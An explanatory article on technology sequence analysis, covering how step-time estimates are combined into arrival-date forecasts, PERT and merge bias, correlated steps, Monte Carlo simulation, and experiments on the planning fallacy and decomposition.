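# Technology sequence analysis: combining time estimates for intermediate steps into a forecast

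## What technology sequence analysis is and where it came from

Technology sequence analysis (TSA) is a method of forecasting when a technology will arrive. The forecaster lists the intermediate steps that have to come first, estimates how long each will take, and combines those estimates statistically into a range of possible dates with a probability for each. The method comes from futures research, the study of long-range developments on behalf of governments and companies, and it closely resembles PERT, a technique for scheduling large engineering projects.

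Suppose a carmaker wants to know when it will be able to buy a new type of battery. Three steps must come first, and each can begin only when the previous one is complete. Chemists have to find a solid electrolyte (the material that carries charge inside the battery) that survives thousands of charges. Engineers then have to find a way to make it in wide, thin sheets. After that, somebody has to build a pilot plant and get it running reliably. Nobody knows how long any of this will take, so for each step the carmaker's experts name three durations that they think are equally likely. The figures here are illustrative.

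| Step | Fast | Middling | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrolyte | 2 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| Sheet process | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Pilot plant | 1 year | 2 years | 6 years |

The durations in the middle column add up to 8 years. They are only one of 27 possible combinations (3 × 3 × 3), and if all 27 are equally likely, the battery will more likely than not take longer than 8 years. Only 11 of the combinations, or about 41%, produce it by then. This is because the estimates are lopsided. The search for an electrolyte could take at most 2 years less than its middle estimate, but up to 8 years more.

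### The vocabulary of an uncertain date

The list of all 27 totals, with the chance of each, is a probability distribution, which shows every possible outcome and how likely it is. The outcomes range from 4 to 21 years. The median, or middle total when they are sorted, is 10 years. The mean, or ordinary average, is 11 years, higher than the median because a few very slow outcomes pull it up. A percentile is the value at or below which a given percentage of the distribution lies. The 10th percentile is 5 years and the 90th is 19, so a careful forecaster would report a median of 10 years with a range of 5 to 19, which is more informative than "8 years".

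All of this assumes that the step times are independent, meaning that knowing how long one step takes doesn't help you predict another. In practice they often share a cause. A material that is hard to find may also be hard to manufacture, and a cut in research funding slows every step at once. Durations that tend to be long together or short together are positively correlated. In the extreme case, all three steps are fast, all are middling, or all are slow. The total is then 4, 8 or 21 years, each with a 1 in 3 chance. The mean is still 11 years, but the median drops to 8 and the chance of a 21-year wait rises from 1 in 27 to 1 in 3. A forecaster who assumes independence when the steps share a cause will usually give too narrow a range.

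### Gordon and the Millennium Project

Credit for TSA goes to Theodore Gordon, an American engineer and futurist who died in early 2024. He had been chief engineer of the Saturn S-IV, a stage of an early Saturn rocket, and later helped to found the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers. In announcing his death, the Millennium Project (2024) named TSA among his contributions, alongside cross-impact analysis, trend impact analysis and several other techniques. These tributes come from colleagues who were not careful about who invented what first. The Millennium Project's *In Loving Memory of Ted Gordon* credits him with ten inventions but lists eleven, including the Delphi panel, though the same writer elsewhere describes him as only one of its pioneers.

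The attribution of TSA fits the other evidence. Gordon wrote the TSA chapter in *Futures Research Methodology* (Glenn and Gordon, 2009), a 39-chapter handbook on ways of studying the future. More than half of the chapters were written by people who had invented the method they described or contributed significantly to it. The series is older than that edition. *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) drew on internal papers of The Futures Group, a consulting firm, so at least one of the handbook's methods was worked on at a consulting firm before it appeared in the series. Cross-impact analysis is closely related to TSA, but it includes the dependence between events that the assumption of independence leaves out. Experts judge how much the occurrence of one event would raise or lower the probability of another.

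### The procedure

The following outline is based on two later descriptions, not on Gordon's own chapter. *Practical Foresight Guide* (Jackson, 2013), a manual from Jackson's consultancy, Shaping Tomorrow, summarises TSA briefly and refers readers to the handbook for more. Hughes wrote *A new model for identifying emerging technologies* (2017) for people in competitive intelligence, whose job is to tell a firm what its rivals, customers and regulators are likely to do next.

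The forecaster begins by fixing the goal, and its wording can change the forecast considerably. If the carmaker had asked when a laboratory would show a working cell, the pilot plant would drop out of the list of steps and the forecast date would be years earlier. In Hughes's account, the experts estimate the time until a technology is "market ready". That is a demanding goal, and it still needs a definition that an outside observer could apply.

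The forecaster works backward from the goal, asking what would have to exist immediately before it, then before that, until the chain reaches things that people can already do. Textbooks, including O'Reilly's *Technology Forecasting Methods*, divide forecasting methods into extrapolative ones, which extend present trends, and normative ones, which look backward from a desired future to the developments it needs. TSA doesn't fit neatly into either category because the forecaster finds the steps by working backward from the goal, then calculates their dates forward from today.

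The steps and the links between them then go into a diagram, the network. In the battery case it is a single line. If engineers could develop the sheet process on a stand-in material while the chemists were still searching, those two steps would run side by side, and the pilot plant would have to wait for both. According to Jackson, the benefits of TSA include handling many intermediate links and combining the analyses of separate technologies that share elements. For example, a solid electrolyte might serve both cars and electricity grids, and one estimate of its step time would then be used in both forecasts.

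Jackson's next step is to choose experts and collect their estimates, before constructing the network. This order makes sense if the experts are also the people who know what the steps are, but any blind spot they share will then affect the structure of the network as well as the numbers on it. Hughes has a similar worry about expert consultation in general, which she says tends to stay within a single industry. In her example, camera manufacturers probably never considered that telephones might threaten their business.

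The forecaster then uses the estimates to compute the distribution of arrival dates. It is possible to list 27 combinations by hand, but real networks have far too many, so forecasters usually use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random duration for every step, calculates the arrival date, repeats this thousands of times and records the spread of results. Jackson counts the need for sophisticated software among the drawbacks of TSA, along with time, cost and training, although elsewhere in the same guide he lists risk-analysis programs that run inside Excel.

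The last operation is to test which steps matter most by changing one estimate at a time and recalculating. Fixing the electrolyte at its middle estimate of 4 years narrows the range of possible totals from 4–21 years to 6–13. Fixing the sheet process at its middle estimate instead narrows the range only to 5–20. A carmaker with money for one research grant, or one more round of expert interviews, can therefore see that it is better spent on the electrolyte. Jackson recommends TSA for similar uses, namely exploring policy questions and comparing routes for investment. These uses are available immediately, before anyone can tell whether the forecast is accurate. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Academies, 2010) points out that nobody can know a forecast's accuracy beforehand unless it states something already known.

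### Scheduling tasks and forecasting inventions

The US Navy developed PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, in 1958 to manage the Polaris submarine missile programme. Its planners drew a network of tasks, gave each task a range of durations, and computed when the whole project would be finished and which tasks were likely to delay it. TSA forecasters use a similar network and similar calculations.

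Jackson distinguishes TSA from PERT too sharply by saying that the links represent probabilities in TSA and durations in PERT. PERT durations are also uncertain, and Jackson himself mentions that a TSA user can try out different durations. The more important difference is what the boxes on the diagram represent. In PERT, they are known tasks that somebody has already taken on. Similar tasks have usually been completed before, and the project manager can move people to one that falls behind. In TSA, the forecaster is estimating the dates of inventions. Nobody may be working on a given step yet, nobody may ever work on it, or it may be physically impossible.

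The calculation changes if a step might never succeed. Suppose the experts decide that there is a 20% chance that no suitable electrolyte exists, and leave their other estimates as they were. The chance that the battery has arrived by any given year falls by a fifth, and the median moves from 10 years to 12. The forecast no longer has a 90th percentile, because the chance of arrival never rises above 80%. It also has no mean, because dates can't be averaged when some of them are "never". Forecasts of this kind therefore have to state the chance of eventual arrival separately from the timing. Using the PERT calculation unchanged in effect assumes that every step eventually succeeds.

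A manager who leaves a task off the list soon finds out, but a forecaster who leaves out a necessary step gets a date that is too early and may not learn of the mistake for a decade. A forecaster who overlooks an alternative route, such as a liquid electrolyte that turns out to be good enough, gets a date that is too late. In a text on technological forecasting, the Government of Canada (1974) held that nobody can predict specific inventions, but that one can forecast the necessary next steps in a succession of changes within a closed system. The battery case fits that description fairly well. A goal whose later steps depend on discoveries nobody has yet imagined does not, and its network will be least reliable near the goal.

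### Neighbouring methods, and a looser form

Several other techniques resemble TSA or supply material for it. Trend extrapolation, as Penn State's *Technological Forecasting* defines it, projects the trend of past data into the future, and it needs no list of steps. In a Delphi panel, experts answer questions anonymously in repeated rounds, with feedback between rounds; the panel can provide the estimates for a TSA but does not combine them. A relevance tree breaks a goal down into its requirements, level by level, without putting dates on them. A roadmap sets out targets and milestones for organisations that intend to meet them, so it is closer to a plan than to a forecast. Like TSA, backcasting starts from a future state and works backwards, but Jackson notes as a weakness that it assumes the desired future will come about.

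Hughes uses the name TSA for something looser than the calculation above. In her version, analysts still work backwards from a desired technology, and a panel of experts still judges the technologies on the way to it. But they produce a decision tree, which gives a probability for each outcome and updates the probabilities of later events as earlier ones occur. The tree looks like a simple network of required steps, but its branches are alternatives, only one of which will come true, whereas every branch of the network has to be complete before the goal is reached. A firm can use such a tree to estimate how likely a technology is, but to estimate when it will arrive, the firm also needs step times and a rule for combining them. Revising probabilities as events unfold is useful in either version. For example, once the chemists have found their electrolyte after 3 years, the 12-year case is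 ruled out, and the forecaster should recompute the whole distribution.

Hughes also applies the name to some academic studies that trace the order of events in past innovations to learn which sequences within a firm lead to successful products. These studies are useful for other purposes, but they don't make forecasts. She found little public evidence of the method being used on whole industries or countries. She thinks this is probably because researchers could not get an accurate view of the work going on outside individual firms, and she proposes to fill that gap with machine searches of the scientific literature. The shortage of forecasts published under the method's name makes it hard to check how well it has worked. People who forecast advanced AI using intermediate milestones mostly do the same calculation without calling it technology sequence analysis.

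## How step times are combined

Listing all 27 combinations worked for the battery because it had three steps in a single line, each with only three possible durations. Most networks branch, and a step can take any length of time, so a forecaster needs a rule for each way steps can join.

- If each step has to wait for the one before it, the steps are in series and their times add.
- If the steps run side by side and the goal needs all of them, it arrives with the slowest, so the forecaster takes the maximum.
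- If there are several alternative routes and any one is enough, the goal arrives with the fastest, so the forecaster takes the minimum.
- If a step may never succeed, the forecaster gives it some probability of an infinite duration. A sum or a maximum that includes an infinite duration is infinite. A minimum is infinite only if every route is.

A larger network combines these. For example, a pilot plant that needs a sheet process and either of two electrolytes starts at the maximum of the process time and the minimum of the two electrolyte times.

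### Three identical steps in every arrangement

The arrangement makes a large difference even when the steps stay the same. For example, three steps might each have a median of 4 years and a 90th percentile of 12. Their times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell-shaped normal curve. A lognormal time is never negative, and here it is as likely to be at least three times the median as it is to be at most a third of the median, so the 10th percentile is 1.3 years. The mean is 5.8 years, and the standard deviation is 6.0 years.

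Real project data support this choice reasonably well. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, report that the lognormal was plausible in every set of task times they and their colleagues tested, although some sets needed a correction because people had reported early finishes as "on time". The standard deviation was typically about as large as the mean, as it is here. But those tasks belonged to managed projects, and invention times may well be more spread out.

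Suppose first that the steps are in series and independent. The three means add to 17.3 years. The variances, which are the squares of the standard deviations, also add when steps are independent, and they give the total a standard deviation of 10.4 years. There is no exact formula for the percentiles of such a sum, so Trietsch and Baker use an established approximation, which treats the sum as another lognormal with the same mean and variance:

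s² = ln(1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

median = mean / exp(s²/2)

Here s is 0.56 and the median is about 15 years. The 80% range (10th to 90th percentile) is about 7 to 30 years. The exact 10th percentile is nearer 7.6, but this error is trivial compared with the uncertainty in any expert's estimate. Adding the three medians gives 12 years, but the chance of completing all three steps by then is only about 35%. Each step has a 10% chance of taking more than 12 years by itself, so the chance that at least one does is 27%.

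If all three steps run in parallel and the goal needs every one, the chance of reaching it by year t is F(t)³, where F(t) is the chance that a single step is complete by then. That chance is 1 in 8 at 4 years. The median is about 8 years, and the 80% range is roughly 4 to 19 years. If any one of the three steps is enough, the chance is 1 − (1 − F(t))³, which is 7 in 8 at 4 years. The median is then about 2 years, and the 80% range is 0.8 to 4.3 years.

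The possibility of failure widens the gap between these arrangements. If each step has an independent 20% chance of never succeeding and the goal needs all three, the chance of ever reaching it falls to 0.8³, or 51%. The median rises to about 45 years for steps in series and about 32 for steps in parallel. With three alternative routes, the chance that all of them fail is less than 1%, and the median rises only from 2.0 years to 2.3. This assumes that the routes fail for separate reasons. If all three rely on the same unproven physical effect, they may all fail together, and the chance of eventual success is then close to 80%.

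### PERT's three-point formulas

PERT's designers wanted a calculation that engineers could feed with simple judgements. For each task, an expert gives an optimistic duration a, a most likely duration m and a pessimistic duration b. The planner then computes

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

standard deviation = (b − a) / 6

The formulas are based on the beta distribution, a family of curves confined between two endpoints. The planner then finds the critical path, the chain of tasks with the largest total mean time, and adds up the means and variances along it. The planner treats the total time as normally distributed to calculate the chance of finishing by a given date.

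The results depend heavily on what the expert understands by "optimistic" and "pessimistic". In the three-step example, the most likely duration of each step is 1.9 years. If the expert gives the 10th and 90th percentiles as a and b, the formulas produce a mean of 3.5 years and a standard deviation of 1.8, far below the true 5.8 and 6.0. The estimated total for three such steps in series is then 10.5 years, with an 80% range of about 7 to 14. If the expert gives the 1st and 99th percentiles instead (about six months and 29 years), the total is 19 years with a range of 8 to 29, which is fairly close to the correct range. But few experts would give 29 years as the pessimistic estimate for a step they think will most likely take about 2.

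The US Air Force found that its PERT forecasts were consistently wrong and asked the RAND Corporation to find out why. The resulting study, MacCrimmon and Ryavec's *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964), separates the errors in individual task times from the errors in combining them. According to Ballesteros-Pérez (2017), in *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics*, MacCrimmon and Ryavec concluded that the choice of the beta curve hardly mattered, since a triangular distribution would have given almost identical results. Imprecise estimates mattered more, though errors in different tasks would partly cancel. Sullivan and Hayya (1978), in *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis*, report that the study's worst-case errors were 33% in the mean and 17% in the standard deviation, and that errors in realistic situations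 were less than 5% or 10%.

Those verdicts overstate PERT's accuracy when the spread is wide. Trietsch and Baker put the limit of a good beta approximation at a standard deviation of about two thirds of the mean. The three-step example exceeds that limit, as did 80% of the cases they tested. The claim that the shape of the curve is unimportant holds if the mean and variance stay fixed, because sums of several independent times tend to have similar distributions whatever the original curves, but not if only a, m and b stay fixed. Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, ran the same small network with the same three estimates for every task and three different curves. The expected finish was 67.0 time units with beta distributions, 71.7 with triangular ones and 77.6 with uniform ones, which make every duration between a and b equally likely. Because the three estimates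 don't fully specify a distribution, it is safer to ask experts directly for percentiles, such as the median and 90th percentile used here.

### Merge bias

The most serious error that MacCrimmon and Ryavec confirmed occurs where parallel paths meet. PERT dates the junction using only the path with the largest mean, so its forecast is too early on average. Schedulers call this error merge bias.

The proof takes a few lines. Let X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ be the times of n paths that must all be complete.

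1. In every possible outcome, the maximum of the times is at least as large as X₁, at least as large as X₂, and so on.
2. Averaging over outcomes preserves an inequality, so E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ E[Xᵢ] for every path i, where E denotes the mean.
3. This holds for every path, including the one with the largest mean. Therefore E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ]).

PERT dates a junction by the path with the largest mean time, but the junction's true mean is later unless that path is always the slowest. This result doesn't assume independence or any particular distribution. A similar argument works for medians, because the chance that every path is complete by a given date can't exceed the chance for any single path. With alternative routes the error runs in the opposite direction, so dating the goal by the route with the smallest mean gives a forecast that is too late.

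Dice show the effect on a small scale. One die averages 3.5, the higher of two dice averages about 4.5, and the highest of three averages nearly 5. For the three lognormal steps in parallel, even with the correct mean for every step, PERT's rule gives an expected finish of 5.8 years, while the true figure is 10.3 years.

The gap is much narrower when the paths are more predictable. Van Slyke simulated parallel paths with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of only 1.

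| Parallel paths, all required | Expected finish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 10.55 |
| 3 | 10.86 |
| 5 | 11.24 |
| 10 | 11.65 |

In his example, three paths delay the expected finish by about 9%, compared with 77% in the lognormal example, where the standard deviation is as large as the mean. Merge bias grows with the uncertainty of the paths, so it matters more for inventions than for most construction work. It shrinks when one path is much shorter than the other. When Van Slyke reduced the mean of one of two paths from 10 to 8, two standard deviations below the other, the expected finish fell to 10.04 and the bias almost disappeared.

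The chance of meeting a deadline also shrinks quickly as more steps have to finish on time. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) scheduling advice, gives the example of two test programmes that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and a third test with the same odds reduces it to 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 paths leading into it and was already five days behind. The programme had not done a schedule risk analysis because its contract didn't require one.

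Malcolm and his co-authors, who invented PERT, briefly acknowledged in *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (1959) that their simplification always makes expected times too small. Fulkerson's *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks* (1962) offers a better approximation, which still underestimates the times but is never worse than PERT's. The errors can be large in unfavourable networks. Sullivan and Hayya cite an example by Hartley and Wortham in which PERT's expected finish was too early by 172%. A duration can't be underestimated by more than 100% of its true value, so the percentage is presumably relative to PERT's own figure, which would make the true duration 2.7 times PERT's estimate.

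No simple formula removes the bias from a general network. Ballesteros-Pérez explains that forecasters would want a family of probability distributions that keeps its form both when adding times and when taking their maximum. The normal distribution keeps its form only for addition, and no family that works for maxima also works for addition. His M-PERT method uses normal approximations to merge the network bit by bit. It also allows for alternative routes, repeated attempts and correlated steps, which the original PERT did not. Most forecasters use simulation instead.

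### Correlation between steps

The battery example showed that steps with a shared cause produce a wider range of totals. The table uses continuous step times to show how much of the forecast comes from the assumption of independence alone. It compares three independent steps with three perfectly correlated ones, which always take the same time as each other.

| Arrangement | Independent: median (80% range) | Perfectly correlated: median (80% range) |
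|---|---|---|
| In series | 15 years (7 to 30) | 12 years (4 to 36) |
| In parallel, all required | 8 years (4 to 19) | 4 years (1.3 to 12) |
| In parallel, any one enough | 2 years (0.8 to 4.3) | 4 years (1.3 to 12) |

If three steps in series always take the same time as each other, the total is three times the time for one step, and so is every percentile. The mean total is 17.3 years whether or not the steps are correlated. Independence narrows the range because a faster step usually offsets a slow one. It also raises the median, because a chain of independent steps is likely to contain at least one slow step, whereas perfectly correlated steps are all slow together. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence therefore sets the median too late and understates the chance of both a very early and a very late arrival.

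When steps run in parallel, independent step times make the forecast later if the goal needs every step, because any one of them could be slow. They make it earlier if the steps are alternative routes to the goal, because any one of them could succeed quickly. If the step times are perfectly correlated, both effects disappear and three parallel steps behave exactly like one.

Assuming independence also makes the range depend on how finely the forecaster divides the work. Suppose an expert gives one step a range from a to b, so that PERT's standard deviation is (b − a)/6. Another forecaster splits the same step into four equal parts and gives each a quarter of the range. Each part then has a standard deviation of (b − a)/24, and combining the four as independent parts gives (b − a)/12. Splitting the step halves the standard deviation without adding any information.

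Trietsch and Baker tested independence against records of two groups of projects. For each project, they calculated the probability PERT would have given to finishing within the actual duration, treating the tasks as if they were in series. If PERT's assumptions were right, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In a group of five projects, two were below 1% and another was above 99%, which suggests that the tasks within a project tended to run fast or slow together. In a group of nine, PERT deadlines meant to be 90% safe would have been missed eight times. Trietsch and Baker attribute that mainly to optimistic estimates, so it is weaker evidence of correlation. Both samples are small, but results this extreme would be very unlikely if PERT's assumptions were right.

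Their remedy is to multiply all the step times in a project by one shared random factor, B. If B is high, every step takes longer. If estimates for similar projects have usually been too short, B can also correct for that by having a typical value above 1. The uncertainty in B remains however many steps the network contains, so dividing the work more finely can't shrink the range to zero.

For lognormal steps, the shared factor can be expressed as ρ (rho), the correlation between the logarithms of any two step times, which ranges from 0 for independence to 1 for perfect correlation. If ρ is 0.5 in the series example, the median total is about 13 years and the 80% range is about 5 to 33 years. Choosing ρ is largely a matter of judgement for technologies without a record of comparable projects, and a forecaster who can't justify one value should show the results for several.

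### The Monte Carlo algorithm

Simulation handles every arrangement described so far, including correlated steps and steps that may never succeed. For a network with lognormal step times, it works as follows.

1. List the steps. For each one, record which earlier steps it depends on and whether it needs all of them or any one.
2. For each step, enter the median time M, the spread σ (the standard deviation of the logarithm of the time) and the probability that it never succeeds. In the example, M is 4 years and σ is ln(12/4)/1.28, or about 0.86.
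3. Choose the correlation ρ.
4. Draw one random number Z₀ from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Every step shares this number during the run.
5. For each step j, draw a separate standard normal number Zⱼ and set its time to M × exp(σ(√ρ × Z₀ + √(1 − ρ) × Zⱼ)). Then make the time infinite with the probability that the step never succeeds.
6. Go through the network in order. Start each step at the latest finish among the steps before it if it needs all of them, or the earliest if any one is enough. Add its time to get its own finish. Treat the goal as a final step with a duration of zero.
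7. Record when the goal arrives and which steps determined that date.
8. Return to step 4 and repeat, say 10,000 times.
9. Sort the arrival times. With 10,000 runs, the 5,000th is the median, and the 1,000th and 9,000th mark the 80% range. Report the share of infinite results separately.

In an example run with ρ = 0.5, the shared number is 0.6 and the separate numbers are −0.4, 1.1 and 0.2, which gives step times of 4.5, 11.2 and 6.5 years. In series, the goal arrives after 22.2 years. In parallel, it arrives after 11.2 years if it needs all three steps, and after 4.5 years if any one is enough. The next run draws four new numbers and gives different dates.

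Van Slyke calculated that 10,000 runs are enough to give a 95% chance that the estimated mean lies within a fiftieth of a standard deviation of the true one. They give the same chance that the simulated probability of arrival is accurate to within about 1.6 percentage points at every date. His IBM 7090 took about 20 minutes for a network of 200 tasks with triangular distributions, but computing time is no longer an obstacle at that scale. More runs reduce only random sampling error and don't correct wrong estimates of step times. Van Slyke warned that collecting good data is at least as hard for simulation as for ordinary PERT.

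The records from item 7 also give each step a criticality index, the share of runs in which it was on the path that determined the finish. PERT identifies only one critical path, which can mislead. In one of Van Slyke's examples, the task that most often determined the finishing date was not on PERT's critical path. The index doesn't replace the test of fixing one estimate at a time, because a step can be on the path in every run and still be too predictable to affect the range much.

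### Updating as time passes

When a step remains unfinished, the forecaster discards every duration that the elapsed time has ruled out and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they add to 100%.

One of the example steps has a 50% chance of still being unfinished after 4 years and a 25% chance after 7.1 years. If it is unfinished at 4 years, the median time left is therefore 3.1 years, the time it takes for the original chance to halve from 50% to 25%. If it is unfinished at 8 years, the median time left is 3.7 years. The middle columns below assume that the step eventually succeeds, and the last column assumes that it began with a 20% chance of never succeeding.

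| Years without success | Median time left | Median finish, from the start | Chance of never succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 20% |
| 2 | 3.0 years | 5.0 years | 24% |
| 4 | 3.1 years | 7.1 years | 33% |
| 8 | 3.7 years | 11.7 years | 54% |
| 12 | 4.4 years | 16.4 years | 71% |

The expected time left shrinks at first, then grows, because a long delay is evidence that the step is one of the hard ones. A forecaster using a sound method can therefore keep moving the expected date back, although repeated delays should also raise doubts about the original estimate.

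The shape of the distribution matters a great deal here, though it matters little when many steps are added together. A step with an exponential distribution, where the chance of success in the next year is always the same, would still have 4 years left however long the wait had been. With a normal distribution, the time left would shrink as the wait grew. Experts who agree on the median and the 90th percentile can therefore disagree about how to revise the forecast after a delay. The wait has to be counted from when work on the step could begin, because nobody could have tried and failed before then.

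When the same cause affects several steps, the time one step takes changes the forecast for the others. Suppose the correlation ρ is 0.5 and the median for each remaining step is 4 years. If the first step takes exactly 12 years, that median rises to 6.9 years. If it takes only 1.3 years, the median falls to 2.3 years. A forecaster who assumes independence would keep the median at 4 years in either case, and so would adjust the forecast too little.

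### Errors in the network itself

Sullivan and Hayya note that network models generally assume the planner knows every activity the project requires. Running a simulation thousands of times doesn't test that assumption. If the true path is the three-step series and the forecaster lists only two of the steps, the median drops from 15 years to about 9. The forecast range doesn't widen to signal the omission, and people are poor at noticing what a list leaves out.

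If the forecaster lists all three steps but overlooks a second, independent route to the goal that is just as long, the true median is about 11 years instead of 15. Adding a general allowance for delay would make this forecast worse. An allowance for unknown steps moves the forecast date later, while an allowance for unknown routes moves it earlier, and the forecaster cannot tell from the step times already in the network which allowance should be larger.

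The calculation also goes wrong when finishing one step changes how long later ones take, as when a new design tool lets engineers work twice as fast. A shared factor can't represent this because it makes steps fast or slow together for the whole run, whereas the tool speeds up only the work that remains after it is built. To include the effect, the forecaster has to make later durations depend on the dates of earlier steps and estimate the size of the speed-up.

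## Experiments on splitting an estimate into parts

Even with the right network and a correct simulation, a forecast depends on people's estimates of the step times. TSA relies on decomposition, which means estimating the parts of a quantity and combining them. A holistic estimate is a single direct judgement of the whole. Decomposition should help if people judge the parts better than the whole. Experiments testing this with students, programmers and other volunteers have had mixed results, and most of the tasks took between a few minutes and a few months.

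### The planning fallacy

People often believe that their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it by telephoning 37 psychology students who were finishing their honours theses. Each student gave a best estimate of the submission date, as well as dates that assumed everything went as well as possible and as badly as possible. The 33 students who submitted within the next two semesters had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. Fewer than a third of the 37 met their best estimate, and fewer than half met their worst-case date.

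PERT uses three estimates very similar to the ones the students gave. Their average optimistic, best and pessimistic estimates were 27.4, 33.9 and 48.6 days, which PERT's formula combines into an expected time of 35.3 days, still 20 days too short. The formula also assumes that the pessimistic estimate is close to the longest possible duration, but here it was closer to the median. The estimates were still informative, because students who predicted longer times generally took longer (the correlation was 0.77). Multiplying every best estimate by about 1.6 would have removed the average error. Trietsch and Baker's shared factor makes the same kind of correction.

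The same bias appeared in everyday tasks in a second study, of 104 students. School assignments took 10.7 days instead of the predicted 5.8, and other tasks, such as fixing a bicycle, took 9.2 days instead of 5.0. The students were 74% certain, on average, that they would finish their assignments by the predicted time, but only 37% did.

To find out why, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 more students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a school project. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about possible obstacles, and 7% were about past experience. The few who mentioned the past were not significantly more accurate. But in a later study, the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to connect relevant past experience with their predictions.

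This casts some doubt on a method based on listing steps, since the students were already thinking in steps. They planned to start on Tuesday, type the paper at their parents' house and finish on Wednesday. Such a plan contains only the steps needed if nothing goes wrong. A list may therefore help only if it reminds people of work they would otherwise forget.

### Unpacking a task

Unpacking means listing the components of a task before estimating the time for the whole. Kruger and Evans (2004) compared people who did this with people who estimated straight away. One of their scenarios was getting ready for a date, where people can easily forget to include showering or ironing. According to Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, unpacking made the estimates longer and reduced the planning fallacy.

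Later results are less consistent. Huang (2021) randomly assigned workers on Amazon's online task marketplace to one of two surveys and found no evidence that unpacking a to-do list reduced the planning fallacy. Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthens estimates when the uncertainty is aleatory (due to chance, as with traffic on a familiar route) but not when it is epistemic (due to not knowing something that is already settled). Carney had not yet tested whether the longer estimates were closer to actual completion times. If the finding holds up, it limits what unpacking can do for TSA, because a chemist's uncertainty about whether a suitable electrolyte exists is mainly epistemic.

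The order in which people list the steps may matter too. In the experiments in *Backward planning*, people who planned a task backward from its finish predicted later completion times than people who planned it forward. TSA forecasters also work backward from the goal, which may protect them a little against optimism, although the people in the experiments already knew how to do the tasks.

### The segmentation effect

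In an unpacking experiment, people still make one estimate for the whole task. TSA needs a separate estimate for every step, which can lengthen the total in a different way. In three experiments, Forsyth and Burt asked people to allocate time either to a single task or to each of its subtasks. The times for the subtasks added up to significantly more than the time for the whole task, which Forsyth and Burt called the segmentation effect.

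Rounding could produce a similar result. If a task has six parts that take 7 minutes each and people round each part up to 10, the parts add up to an hour, while a person estimating the whole 42-minute task might round it to 45. Forsyth and Burt (2006), in *The effect that rounding to prototypical values has on expected duration estimation*, had already studied how rounding affects the accuracy of time estimates. In the last of the three segmentation experiments, participants marked a point on a time line instead of naming a number. The effect remained, so rounding is probably not the main cause.

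The effect is useful when the estimate for the whole task would have been too short, but it makes an adequate one worse. It also makes the predicted date, like the forecast's range, depend on how finely the forecaster divides the work.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer an explanation of why finer lists raise the total. Their theory concerns judgements of probability, and Kruger and Evans later applied it to time. It holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence for it that a person can bring to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H, as against an alternative A, is

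P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support. A detailed description usually has more support than a brief description of the same event. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" covers exactly the same deaths as "death from an accident", but people tend to judge it more probable, because the list reminds them of causes they had overlooked and makes the others more vivid.

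To test whether people simply take the list as a hint about what the experimenter considers likely, Tversky and Koehler asked participants to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A telephone digit gives no such hint, yet the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

Unpacking can move a forecast in either direction, depending on whether the forecaster unpacks success or failure. Suppose a carmaker's expert gives a support of 3 to the battery arriving by 2040 and 2 to its not arriving. The judged probability of arrival is 3/(3+2), or 60%. If the expert then divides failure into "no electrolyte works", "nobody can manufacture it" and "the funding runs out", with a support of 1 each, the probability of arrival falls to 3/6, or 50%. If the expert instead divides success into a ceramic route and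 a polymer route, with a support of 2 each, it rises to 4/6, or 67%. Listing more required steps therefore tends to make a forecast later, while listing more alternative routes tends to make it earlier.

### Steps missing from the list

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people notice what a list leaves out, using a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full diagram had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Some saw the full diagram, and others saw it with three branches removed.

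Removing a branch does not change why cars break down, so people who saw the shorter diagram should have moved the missing cases into "all other problems". Participants who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures there. Those whose diagram lacked the starting system, ignition and vandalism branches should have put about 47% there, but they put 14%. They attributed most of the missing cases to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics did better, but still put only about half as much in "all other problems" as they should have.

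A forecaster might try to allow for forgotten steps by adding a box labelled "everything else". This experiment suggests that people would greatly underestimate how much belongs in that box, even in their own field. The mechanics also had more experience to draw on than a forecaster of inventions, because they had seen many cars fail to start, while a given technology arrives for the first time only once.

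### Errors in opposite directions

Splitting the listed steps makes a forecast later, which can partly offset the error from leaving out necessary steps, which makes it earlier. Suppose the carmaker's pilot plant will take 2 years to build and a safety certification will then take another 3. A forecaster who correctly estimates 2 years for the plant but overlooks the certification will be 3 years short. Another forecaster also overlooks the certification, but splits the plant into permits, equipment, construction and commissioning and allows a year for each. This forecast is 4 years, only 1 year short.

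The second forecast is closer, but it doesn't deserve more trust. When the plant is ready after 2 years, the forecaster will conclude that the work is ahead of schedule and predict an earlier finish, just as the overlooked certification begins. A forecaster who checks only the final date can't detect this kind of error.

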